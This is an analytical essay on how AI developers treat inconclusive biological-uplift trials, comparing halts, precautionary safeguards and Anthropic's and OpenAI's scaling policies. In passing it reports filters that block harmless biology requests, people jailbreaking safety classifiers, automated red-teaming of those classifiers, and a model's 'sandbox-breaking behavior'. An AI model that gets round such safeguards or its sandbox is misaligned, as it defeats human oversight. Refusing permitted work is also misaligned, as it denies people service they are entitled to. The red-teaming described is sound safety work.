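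Still, a more capable model doesn't help an attacker unless it is stolen or released, though greater capability would make either more harmful. And stopping training does nothing about gains that come from new ways of prompting a model already on sale. For biological uplift, then, the objection largely succeeds. After an inconclusive result, the developer should first hold back wider access to the model. The result is also a good reason to stop training if the developer can't protect the next model or intends to publish it.

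### Whether the halt would ever end

The other main objection is that a harmless model could stay on hold because trials may never recruit enough participants to rule out the threshold. Suppose a new trial had the same 6.6% success rate in its control arm as Active Site's, and the models made no difference. By the usual approximation, it would need about 1,250 participants for a 90% chance that its whole 95% interval fell below 2. If the true ratio were 1.32, the post-hoc estimate for that sequence, it would need about 3,000, roughly twenty times as many as Active Site recruited.

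Wasil and colleagues' figure of 1 in 100,000 is even harder to establish with a trial. If nobody in a group succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of people. To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 novices would succeed, researchers would need about 300,000 participants and no successes. The figure refers to the risk of a catastrophe, which also depends on how many people try and what stops them, so a developer would have to rely mostly on other evidence to show that the risk is that low.

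A training halt gives researchers time to finish a large trial before a newer model replaces the one they are testing, but this helps only if someone pays for the trial.

The rule could accept weaker proof, such as an 80% interval. The upper end for Active Site's core sequence would then fall to about 1.8, and the trial would exclude a doubling. But a model that exactly doubled the success rate would pass about one trial in 10, instead of one in 40. A new trial would also still need about 1,900 people if the true ratio were 1.32.

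Whether one in 10 is acceptable depends on what the result would permit. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends that assessors set the required evidence according to how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what alternatives exist. On that basis, 80% might be enough to resume training in a secure facility, where the developer can stop again, but it would be a poor standard for publishing weights.

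The rule can also accept a different kind of evidence, such as proof that safeguards prevent misuse regardless of how much uplift the model gives. Such proof is also hard to provide. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model. None of them succeeded on all ten test cases, but several people beat a public version of the challenge within five days of its opening.

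An expiry date guarantees that a halt will end, but it weakens the pressure to produce evidence, because a developer can wait out a six-month halt instead of running the trial it would need to end an indefinite one. Finke adds that companies confident of expiry could spend the time preparing a larger effort, and that everyone with an interest could time their lobbying to the date. He still prefers a fixed term because it is easy to verify and gives a new organisation time to work out better conditions. However, if a halt expires without new evidence, the model is no safer than when work stopped.

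Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with no end date, and they expect that the work needed to make superintelligence safe could take decades. A review conference meets every three years, but relaxing the limits permanently requires the consent of both the United States and China, so either can keep them in place by refusing. Finke's halt ends after five years unless the member states agree to extend it. A rule for uplift trials also has to specify whether work resumes or the halt continues if the outside body can't agree when the six months are up and the evidence is still missing.

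## Continuing as though the threshold had been crossed

A developer can accept the rule-out standard without halting. If it cannot show that a model is below the threshold, it applies the safeguards that a crossed threshold would require and continues. With T = 2, the Active Site result would lead such a developer to add filters and tighten security while keeping the model on sale. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models on this basis.

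### Why safeguards might be enough

A halt withholds the whole model, although only a tiny share of requests could help anyone make a weapon, and safeguards can target that share. A filter against detailed help with dangerous biology leaves programmers, teachers and most scientists with nearly the same service, though it will block some legitimate research. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and that safeguards would prevent 90% of the misuse it would then make possible. The remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3% of the risk from an unprotected model known to have crossed it. Withholding the model would remove that 3% too, but would also prevent all its legitimate uses. In practice, the 90% figure would be especially hard to check because a developer sees only the attempts it detects.

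This default also avoids a scientific dispute that may take years to settle. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the published biological tests of eight AI companies and concluded that they are not strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, mainly because the tests reveal so little. A low score on a set of questions is a good sign that a model adds little danger, but a high score is ambiguous. Some sceptics think that most novices will fail whatever a model tells them, because they lack skills that people learn only by doing. Ho and Berg took that objection seriously and still judged Anthropic's extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4 largely justified, because nobody could exclude the risk.

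Safeguards are also easy to reverse. A developer can loosen a filter with a software update, and it can withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers, though it can't undo the harm if the safeguards fail. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post that criticises OpenAI's rules, also supports continuing, on the grounds that biological and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for models available only through a developer's service, since people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything large happened. That seems more plausible for cyberattacks than for a contagious disease, where the first misuse that anyone notices could be an outbreak.

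A milder default also makes it easier for a company to admit doubt. The company has a strong reason to call a trial conclusive if an unresolved result would stop sales, but much less reason if it would only bring in filters the company has already built. Anthropic gave another reason for acting early with Claude Opus 4, saying it could develop, test and refine the protections before it needed them.

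All of this depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* warns that safeguards may be unable to pass the required tests if the company releases the weights. For a developer that usually publishes its weights, acting as though the threshold had been crossed would therefore usually mean withholding them.

### How Anthropic's policy worked

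Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025 and has since been replaced by version 3, is a useful example because it put the default in writing. Its threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model clearly below that threshold needed only Anthropic's baseline safeguards, called ASL-2 (for "AI safety level"), while a model above it needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards.

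The process began with a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model. A model qualified if its results on automated tests had improved by as much as would be expected from a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or if six months of better prompting and fine-tuning methods had accumulated. Models that qualified then went through a full assessment, ideally within about a month.

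For that assessment, Anthropic had to make a case with four parts:

- It had to map the most likely and most serious routes to harm, and argue that it had not left out any route with substantial risk.
- It needed strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and had to check that low scores did not come from a badly designed test.
- It had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful help from the model. They had to work with a version that had no safety training, since an attacker might get around that training or steal the weights.
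- It had to forecast, informally, whether more training or better techniques would raise the scores before the next round of tests.

The case had to show that the model was *sufficiently* below the threshold, which is stricter than U < T. The margin had to cover improvements a moderately resourced group could make after the test, including to a stolen copy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the case succeeded. Before deploying the model, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

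If Anthropic could not make the case that a model was below the threshold, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". This step required no positive evidence of danger. In a footnote, Anthropic predicted a substantial period in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but it would still be unable to rule out the risk. If tests showed that a model was just below the threshold, the policy also let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step until the stronger safeguards were ready.

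To act as though the threshold had been crossed, Anthropic had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and make a separate case that they worked. It had to show that testers with realistic resources who tried to misuse the model were highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help from it consistently. It also had to show that it was well protected against theft by criminals, terrorist groups and most other hackers.

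Anthropic also had to test whether the model was far enough below the next threshold, which concerned help to state weapons programmes. The ASL-3 security standard did not cover state hackers who target the company specifically, on the assumption that the model would not add much to what their governments could already do. Only a test against the higher threshold could support that assumption. Without that test, a developer unsure whether a model has crossed one threshold might choose safeguards that are too weak because the model has already crossed the next.

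The policy could still lead to a halt if the safeguards were missing. Anthropic first had to look for interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were not enough, it had to withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which protection was lacking. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place, but training could then resume even if the filters for customers were still inadequate. That fits the earlier conclusion that a training pause mainly addresses theft.

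### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 calls the decision a "precautionary, provisional action". Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could not clearly rule that out. It did rule out the next threshold for Opus 4, and it released Sonnet 4 with the baseline safeguards.

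Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial that involved no laboratory work. Groups of 8 to 10 outside participants had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps.

The control group scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for the group with Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic reports an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4, but these are ratios of average scores and do not measure how many more people would succeed. Every participant made at least one critical error in their plan.

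Anthropic had set two benchmarks. An uplift of 2.8 or less (A in the earlier notation) would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more (B) would create significant additional risk. The Opus 4 result of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic described it as close enough that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

That can be reasonable because the groups were small. The scores for the control group and the Opus 4 group each had a margin of ±13 percentage points. The usual approximation gives an interval for the ratio of about 1.4 to 4.4 if those margins are 95% limits, about 1.8 to 3.6 if they are standard deviations among participants, and about 0.8 to 7.6 if they are standard errors. The upper end is above 2.8 in every case, so the result would also have been unresolved under a rule based on intervals.

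The other evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models over three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. For two long virology tasks done by computer, Anthropic used three zones much like those in the earlier section. A score below 50% ruled the threshold out, a score above 80% counted as evidence that it had been crossed, and a score in between meant more evaluation was needed. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, slightly fewer than an older Claude model and far short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

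Anthropic's safeguards focused on weapons. According to Anthropic, classifiers, separate programs that check text, monitored questions and answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of harmful biological and chemical information. Staff looked for ways around them, partly by paying outsiders to report any they found. The aim was to stop people from obtaining long chains of useful instructions, not to block every isolated fact. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, so that a thief copying such a large file would be more likely to be caught.

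The new safeguards blocked every harmful response when Anthropic reran its biology prompts. This is some evidence that the filters worked on ordinary test questions, but a determined attacker would try less obvious ones.

### OpenAI and the absence of definitive evidence

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set a "High" threshold for models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A model at that level needs strong safeguards against misuse before release and tighter security during development. OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic measured it against those of 2023. A trial whose control group uses today's internet may therefore slightly understate uplift as either company defines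 it.

OpenAI's framework set a default less clearly than Anthropic's policy did. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, read the test results and could find that a model had crossed the threshold, find that it had not, or ask for deeper research. The company's leadership then made the final decision. But OpenAI committed to start work on safeguards when a model appeared likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

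In the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High anyway. OpenAI reasoned that earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that later improvements could together push a model past it even if each looked minor on its own. The argument also applies to other models, because a developer that asks only whether each new model is much more dangerous than the last could cross a threshold without ever recording a large change.

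OpenAI's biological tests for the product did not include a randomized trial with novices. Seven experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could help graduate students a great deal, but they also found incorrect details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that depend on searching the literature, while an earlier OpenAI model averaged 1.5. The agent did no better than its predecessors on a set of virology problems. These results can support a judgement that the risk is hard to exclude, but they can't be used to calculate an interval for uplift.

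OpenAI added a fast filter that picked out conversations about biology and a slower, more capable model that checked them for dangerous content. The system covered all of the agent's traffic. The company could ban users, and planned to offer a less restricted version to vetted researchers. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though he could not be certain that it would enable a novice to cause severe harm.

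OpenAI used almost the same words when it treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, as High in biology. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union, the company reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI presents this as an example of past caution and does not promise to do the same for every future model, so it has more freedom to stop following the rule-out standard than a company whose policy requires it. OpenAI applied the same standard outside biology in August 2026, when it could not rule out that a new model had reached the company's highest level for cyberattacks.

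### How the developers compare

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out critical capability levels, beyond which a model without safeguards could pose a severe risk. The company's early-warning tests have alert thresholds below those levels, so an alert should leave time to respond. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, as a standard part of development. In April 2026 it introduced "tracked" levels in some fields. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes them but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

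An alert threshold helps when a model is steadily getting more capable, but the developer still needs a default. Suppose the critical level is a risk ratio of 3 and the alert threshold is 2. The Active Site estimate of 0.79 is below both, but the upper end of its interval, 2.62, is above the alert threshold. The developer would add safeguards if the alert depends on the interval but not if it depends on the estimate, so the rule has to specify which one to use.

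Other companies' wording calls for evidence of danger. In the extracts METR collected in December 2025, Amazon commits to apply safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a critical threshold. Meta commits to stop development if it assesses that a model has reached its critical level and it cannot reduce the risk. Read literally, both are rule-in standards, and an unresolved trial would not trigger either commitment. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, would require stronger safeguards when a model's capabilities "could" facilitate biological threats. That wording is closer to a rule-out standard, although it does not specify how likely the threat must be.

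The table shows what each approach would mean for an inconclusive result.

| Developer | Who bears the burden | What triggers the default | What it requires | Who decides | How it is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | The developer | Failure to show that the model is sufficiently below the threshold | Safeguards for a crossed threshold and a test against the next one | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic may remove safeguards if it later clears the model |
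| OpenAI | The developer, in practice | A judgement that it cannot rule the threshold out | For High, misuse safeguards before release and tighter security | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI may lower safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, on conditions |
| Google DeepMind | The developer, once an alert occurs | A result above an alert threshold | Early safeguards and a fuller assessment | The company | Some early safeguards are standard practice, so there is no single step to reverse |
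| Amazon | Whoever claims the model is dangerous | Nothing, until tests demonstrate a crossing | No additional safeguards | The company | Nothing to reverse |
| Meta | Whoever claims the model is dangerous | Nothing, until Meta assesses that the model has reached the level | No additional safeguards | The company | Nothing to reverse |

OpenAI's route for lowering safeguards depends on what its competitors do, not on new evidence about its own model. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that another developer had released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It could then adjust its own safeguards, provided that doing so did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it announced the change, and that it remained more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that safeguards on one model do little good when a similarly capable model is available without them.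 But the clause is a little odd when applied to an unresolved model, because OpenAI may not know whether the rival's model has crossed the threshold either.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) offers a shared standard for such decisions. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 4.1, which METR quotes in part, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. When signatories judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment, tests that failed to reveal the model's full capabilities, and safeguards that people might get around.

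Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again. The Code therefore places the burden on the developer, but the decision depends on the risk that remains after safeguards, not just the model's capability. A company that could not rule out a doubling of novices' success could still proceed if its filters and security made the remaining risk acceptable.

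The Code does not specify the size of the margin, so two companies with the same trial result could reasonably choose different margins and reach opposite decisions. OpenAI includes "appropriate safety margins" in its procedure, and documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that judgement. This record would help a regulator see when to reopen the decision, but a numerical margin fixed before the trial would constrain the company more.

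### What would have cleared Claude Opus 4?

If a developer must rule out a threshold, outsiders need to know what result would do so. Anthropic's published figures do not make that clear. Ho and Berg point out that the company didn't explain where its fivefold benchmark came from or publish the grading scheme. They also note that the control group scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would require an impossible score of 125%.

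If scores cannot exceed 100%, the highest possible uplift in this trial was fourfold, below Anthropic's fivefold benchmark for significant additional risk. Anthropic's alternative benchmark was a raw uplift of at least 0.8. If that means 80 percentage points, meeting it would have required a score of 105%. The trial could then have supported a finding that the risk was acceptable, or left the question open, but no result could have met either benchmark. With a weaker control group that scored 10%, a score of 50% would have been enough for a fivefold uplift.

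The lower benchmark, an uplift of 2.8, is also a problem. It corresponds to a score of 70%, and the Opus 4 group scored 63%. Anthropic considered 63% too close, so the real cut-off must have been lower than 70%, but it did not say how much lower. It also did not apply an interval rule consistently. Sonnet 4 had an uplift of 1.70, and its interval also ends above 2.8 on two of the three readings of the margins. It scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, which put it in the zone that called for more evaluation. Anthropic still cleared it, based on the whole body of evidence.

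That may well have been the right decision. Sonnet 4 did worse than Opus 4 in nearly every relevant comparison, and Deloitte's testers found it similar to an older model that Anthropic had already cleared. Some thresholds are also secret for good reason. Anthropic shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners instead of publishing it, because publication could help an attacker. But a trial's cut-off and the meaning of its margins reveal nothing about how to make a weapon, so a developer could publish both in a prespecified rule and keep the tasks confidential.

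Ruling a threshold out will become harder as models improve, because the tests used to do so depend on models failing them. The virology test that Anthropic used had an expert baseline of 22.1%, and even an older Claude model beat it. Once every new model passes such a test, it can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, and a developer has to rely on laboratory trials or expert judgement. A developer that can't afford a large enough trial will keep the safeguards indefinitely without learning whether they were necessary. The safeguards would then hardly be provisional, though keeping them is far less burdensome than an indefinite halt.

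### Does a precaution ever become a decision?

A developer that calls its safeguards "precautionary" can apply them without stating whether the model is dangerous. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High before the company had definitive evidence. The praise is deserved as far as the immediate risk is concerned, because a filter blocks the same question whether the company believes the model has crossed the threshold or cannot rule that out.

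The lack of a conclusion matters more over time. A government deciding whether to strengthen its defences against outbreaks would want to know whether a leading developer believes its model helps novices make weapons, and "We cannot rule it out" could describe a 5% chance or a 60% chance. Other developers would also learn more from a finding than from a precaution. Once the safeguards are in place, the company has less reason to pay for a large trial, because a clear result would change little about what it sells.

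A developer that takes a precaution can still investigate whether its models provide uplift, and Anthropic did pay for more research. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with only eight people. The pilot found no sign of uplift, though everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic was also co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and its description of that study fits the Active Site trial.

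However, Anthropic had not said what that answer would change. It said in May 2025 that it could "remove or adjust" the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. Policy 2.2 required the company to review and reapprove its safeguards at least once a year, but set no deadline for deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold. Four months after the release, Anthropic still described the safeguards as precautionary and applied them only to the Claude Opus 4 family.

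The Active Site result suggests how a clearer rule might have worked. The upper end of its main interval was 2.62, just below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable in its written trial. Anthropic had called written trials much weaker proxies for the real world than laboratory work, so it would make some sense to apply the same figure to a laboratory trial. Under that rule, the models of mid-2025 would have passed, and Anthropic could have considered lifting the safeguards. But the trial pooled models from three companies, and one more success in the arm with the models would have changed the result. It would be unwise to remove safeguards from a widely used model on such a narrow margin.

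Anthropic's review of September 2025 and OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 describe precautionary safeguards, but neither describes a case in which a developer removed them after later evidence cleared a model. Developers may still be willing to reverse a precaution. But by the time a trial is complete, the company has usually released a more capable model, and keeping the existing filters costs it little. Safeguards are therefore easier to add than to remove, and a rule should not rely on developers removing them later.

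Outsiders also need to be able to check that the safeguards are real. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's system card, complains that the company did not clearly say whether it had met its High standard for security, and adds that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". The post on OpenAI's rewritten framework likewise finds it very unclear how much assurance about misuse would be enough. Outsiders can see fairly easily whether a company has stopped selling a model, but when it continues with safeguards, they have to trust both its judgement of the model and its account of the safeguards.

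A rule for inconclusive trials could deal with most of these complaints. The developer would publish the upper limit that would clear the model and let independent testers attack the safeguards. It would also set a date, perhaps a year away, on which it had to give its best estimate of the chance that the model had crossed the threshold, even if the trials were still inconclusive. The safeguards would stay in place after that date unless new evidence met the published limit. This would make it harder for the developer to leave the question unanswered for good, without forcing it to claim certainty it lacks.

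## When the required safeguards do not exist

Anthropic could keep selling Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because its stronger safeguards were ready. Provisional continuation always depends on having the safeguards that a crossed threshold requires. If nobody has built them, or the developer can't afford them, the developer has to stop.

Protection becomes harder to provide at each threshold. For Opus 4, Anthropic needed filters and enough security to keep out criminals and most other hackers. For the level above, it would have needed Security Level 4, as defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe this as protection against the theft of model weights by states. They add that Anthropic never clearly defined its own standards for the level above Opus 4's. A company in this position would have to work out what the safeguards are before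 it could build them.

This difference in cost gives a developer a reason to read the same evidence differently at the two thresholds. Suppose the lower threshold's safeguards would cost the developer 2% of its revenue, while a halt at the higher threshold would cost all of it. Admitting that a result is ambiguous would then cost 50 times as much at the higher threshold, even if the result is no more ambiguous.

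### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy removed

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops both that pledge and the duty to treat an unresolved threshold as crossed. Anthropic instead promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, discussing whether it believes it has crossed each threshold and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The policy sets no standard of proof for that belief, so Anthropic could interpret an inconclusive trial either way without violating the policy.

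Version 3.0 also separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The threshold that Opus 4 might have crossed is now called CB-1 and covers known chemical and biological weapons. For CB-1, Anthropic itself promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. The next threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons, and Anthropic promises protections at least as strong for a wider range of uses. Security Level 4 appears only in the recommendations for the industry, as does the requirement that a developer make "a strong argument" that its model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. That requirement is still a rule-out standard, but Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

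Competitors had figured in the policy from the start. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception. If another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. Both versions started from strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax. Version 3.0 starts from weaker ones and promises a delay in two situations:

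- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. This promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If all relevant competitors can make strong arguments for the safety of their own models, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. An unresolved uplift trial in biology therefore can't trigger either promise.

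Later versions did not restore the old duty. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and version 3.3 redefined CB-2. The table shows what happened to the provisions that matter for an inconclusive trial.

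| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot rule out a threshold | It must treat the threshold as crossed | It reports what it believes | It reports what it believes |
| The required safeguards are missing | It must find equivalent measures, or restrict the model and pause training | It must delay only in the two competitor situations | As in 3.0, but it would "strongly consider" pausing in others |
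| Rivals lack equivalent safeguards | It may lower its own | It need not adopt the stricter industry safeguards | It need not adopt the stricter industry safeguards |
| The biological threshold above the one for novices | Substantial uplift for moderately resourced state programmes | Significant help for threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with experts | Ability to replace scarce, world-leading specialists |

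Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 leaves unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to maintain the safeguards it still promises unconditionally.

### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of a broken commitment

Anthropic's main reason was that the risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report a second reason that is more relevant to inconclusive trials. Under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold could require very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached that threshold.

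Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in his own name, he concedes that people could easily have gotten the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. But he points out that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

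Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively because they thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, but admitting a high risk in a Risk Report and defending deployment anyway probably won't. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger. They became more positive on reflection, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest account of its constraints to a promise it would not keep. If Anthropic had left the pledge in place and used the exception for competitors, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small.

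In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports several complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, including that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei replied by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including very aggressive filtering of biology questions and a delay to one of its Mythos models. Those actions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but they don't answer the complaint, which is about what it must do.

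Anthropic did not breach the policy's terms by amending it, because its right to do so was public. But it removed the pledge because it feared that less careful developers would overtake one that paused, a situation it conceded had "not yet arisen". People who had relied on the pledge to bind Anthropic when safety became expensive had good reason to feel misled.

The case for honesty also doesn't justify all of Anthropic's changes. It supports dropping a promise to pause that the company would not keep, but Anthropic could have done that without dropping the burden of proof. It could still have treated an unresolved threshold as crossed, applied every safeguard it had, and published a list of those it lacked, which would have been honest about both the constraints and the doubt.

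### The judgments on novel weapons in 2026

Anthropic's handling of CB-2 was the first major test of the new policy in biology. Version 3.0 had defined the threshold as the ability to "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with experts, to make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. On 26 May 2026, version 3.3 replaced this definition. A model now crosses CB-2 if it can functionally substitute for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to novel weapons. With the model, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs would have to be able to complete the whole project without the leading specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred. The potential harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

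Two weeks later, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also wrote that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

That sentence is very close to the definition Anthropic had just replaced. The model still might not have crossed the old threshold, which required harm far beyond that of COVID-19. The revision dropped that requirement but raised the required capability. Anthropic said it wanted to track the threat of concern more closely, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the revision among the changes to the policy. Replacing a specialist is also a more exact test than "significant help". Still, changing a threshold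 shortly before announcing a close result invites the suspicion that the result influenced the change.

*Behold Mythos!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make weapons. Anthropic still treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, but it did not treat doubt as a crossing at the higher threshold, CB-2. It seems to have required evidence ruling out CB-1 capabilities and relied on its best estimate for CB-2.

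By September, Anthropic had apparently resolved its doubt about CB-1. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", no longer just assuming so as a precaution. It again placed the model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic acted on the remaining doubt about CB-2. HLTH (2026), a health-industry events company, reported in June that Anthropic considered its existing safeguards against biological weapons insufficient because it was concerned about well-resourced attackers. Anthropic therefore sent many biology and chemistry requests from Fable 5, the public version, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Only vetted users could access Mythos 5, the version with looser filters. In its launch post, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes block harmless requests. Mowshowitz, in *Claude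 Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

These filters provided much of what Anthropic's policy would have required if the model had crossed CB-2. The company's plan for that threshold is to extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. The main protection missing is Security Level 4, which the policy recommends but does not require. Its absence matters because the well-resourced groups that worried Anthropic are more likely than novices to try to steal the weights.

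Under version 2.2, the same doubt might have led to a halt. Anthropic would have had to show that Mythos 5 was sufficiently below the threshold for substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes. That would have been hard because Anthropic thought the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. If it could not show this, it would have had to halt unless it had safeguards that it had never clearly defined, or an interim equivalent.

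Anthropic has since relaxed the filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. That is possible, because a more accurate filter can block fewer harmless requests without letting more dangerous ones through, but the number of blocks doesn't show whether the requests now allowed are harmless or dangerous.

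There is some better evidence about the filters themselves. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system Anthropic built to find ways past its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The goal was for the system to match or exceed everything that participants in Anthropic's paid bug-hunting programmes could find. Anthropic compared it with programmes run between April and September and announced in October that, by its own assessment, it had met the goal. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable's strong safeguards as the reason Anthropic can offer the model to everyone, so the public release depends heavily on their quality.

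### What result would have crossed CB-2?

The fullest evidence concerns Mythos 5.2, also released in November. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams used the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. In the first scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

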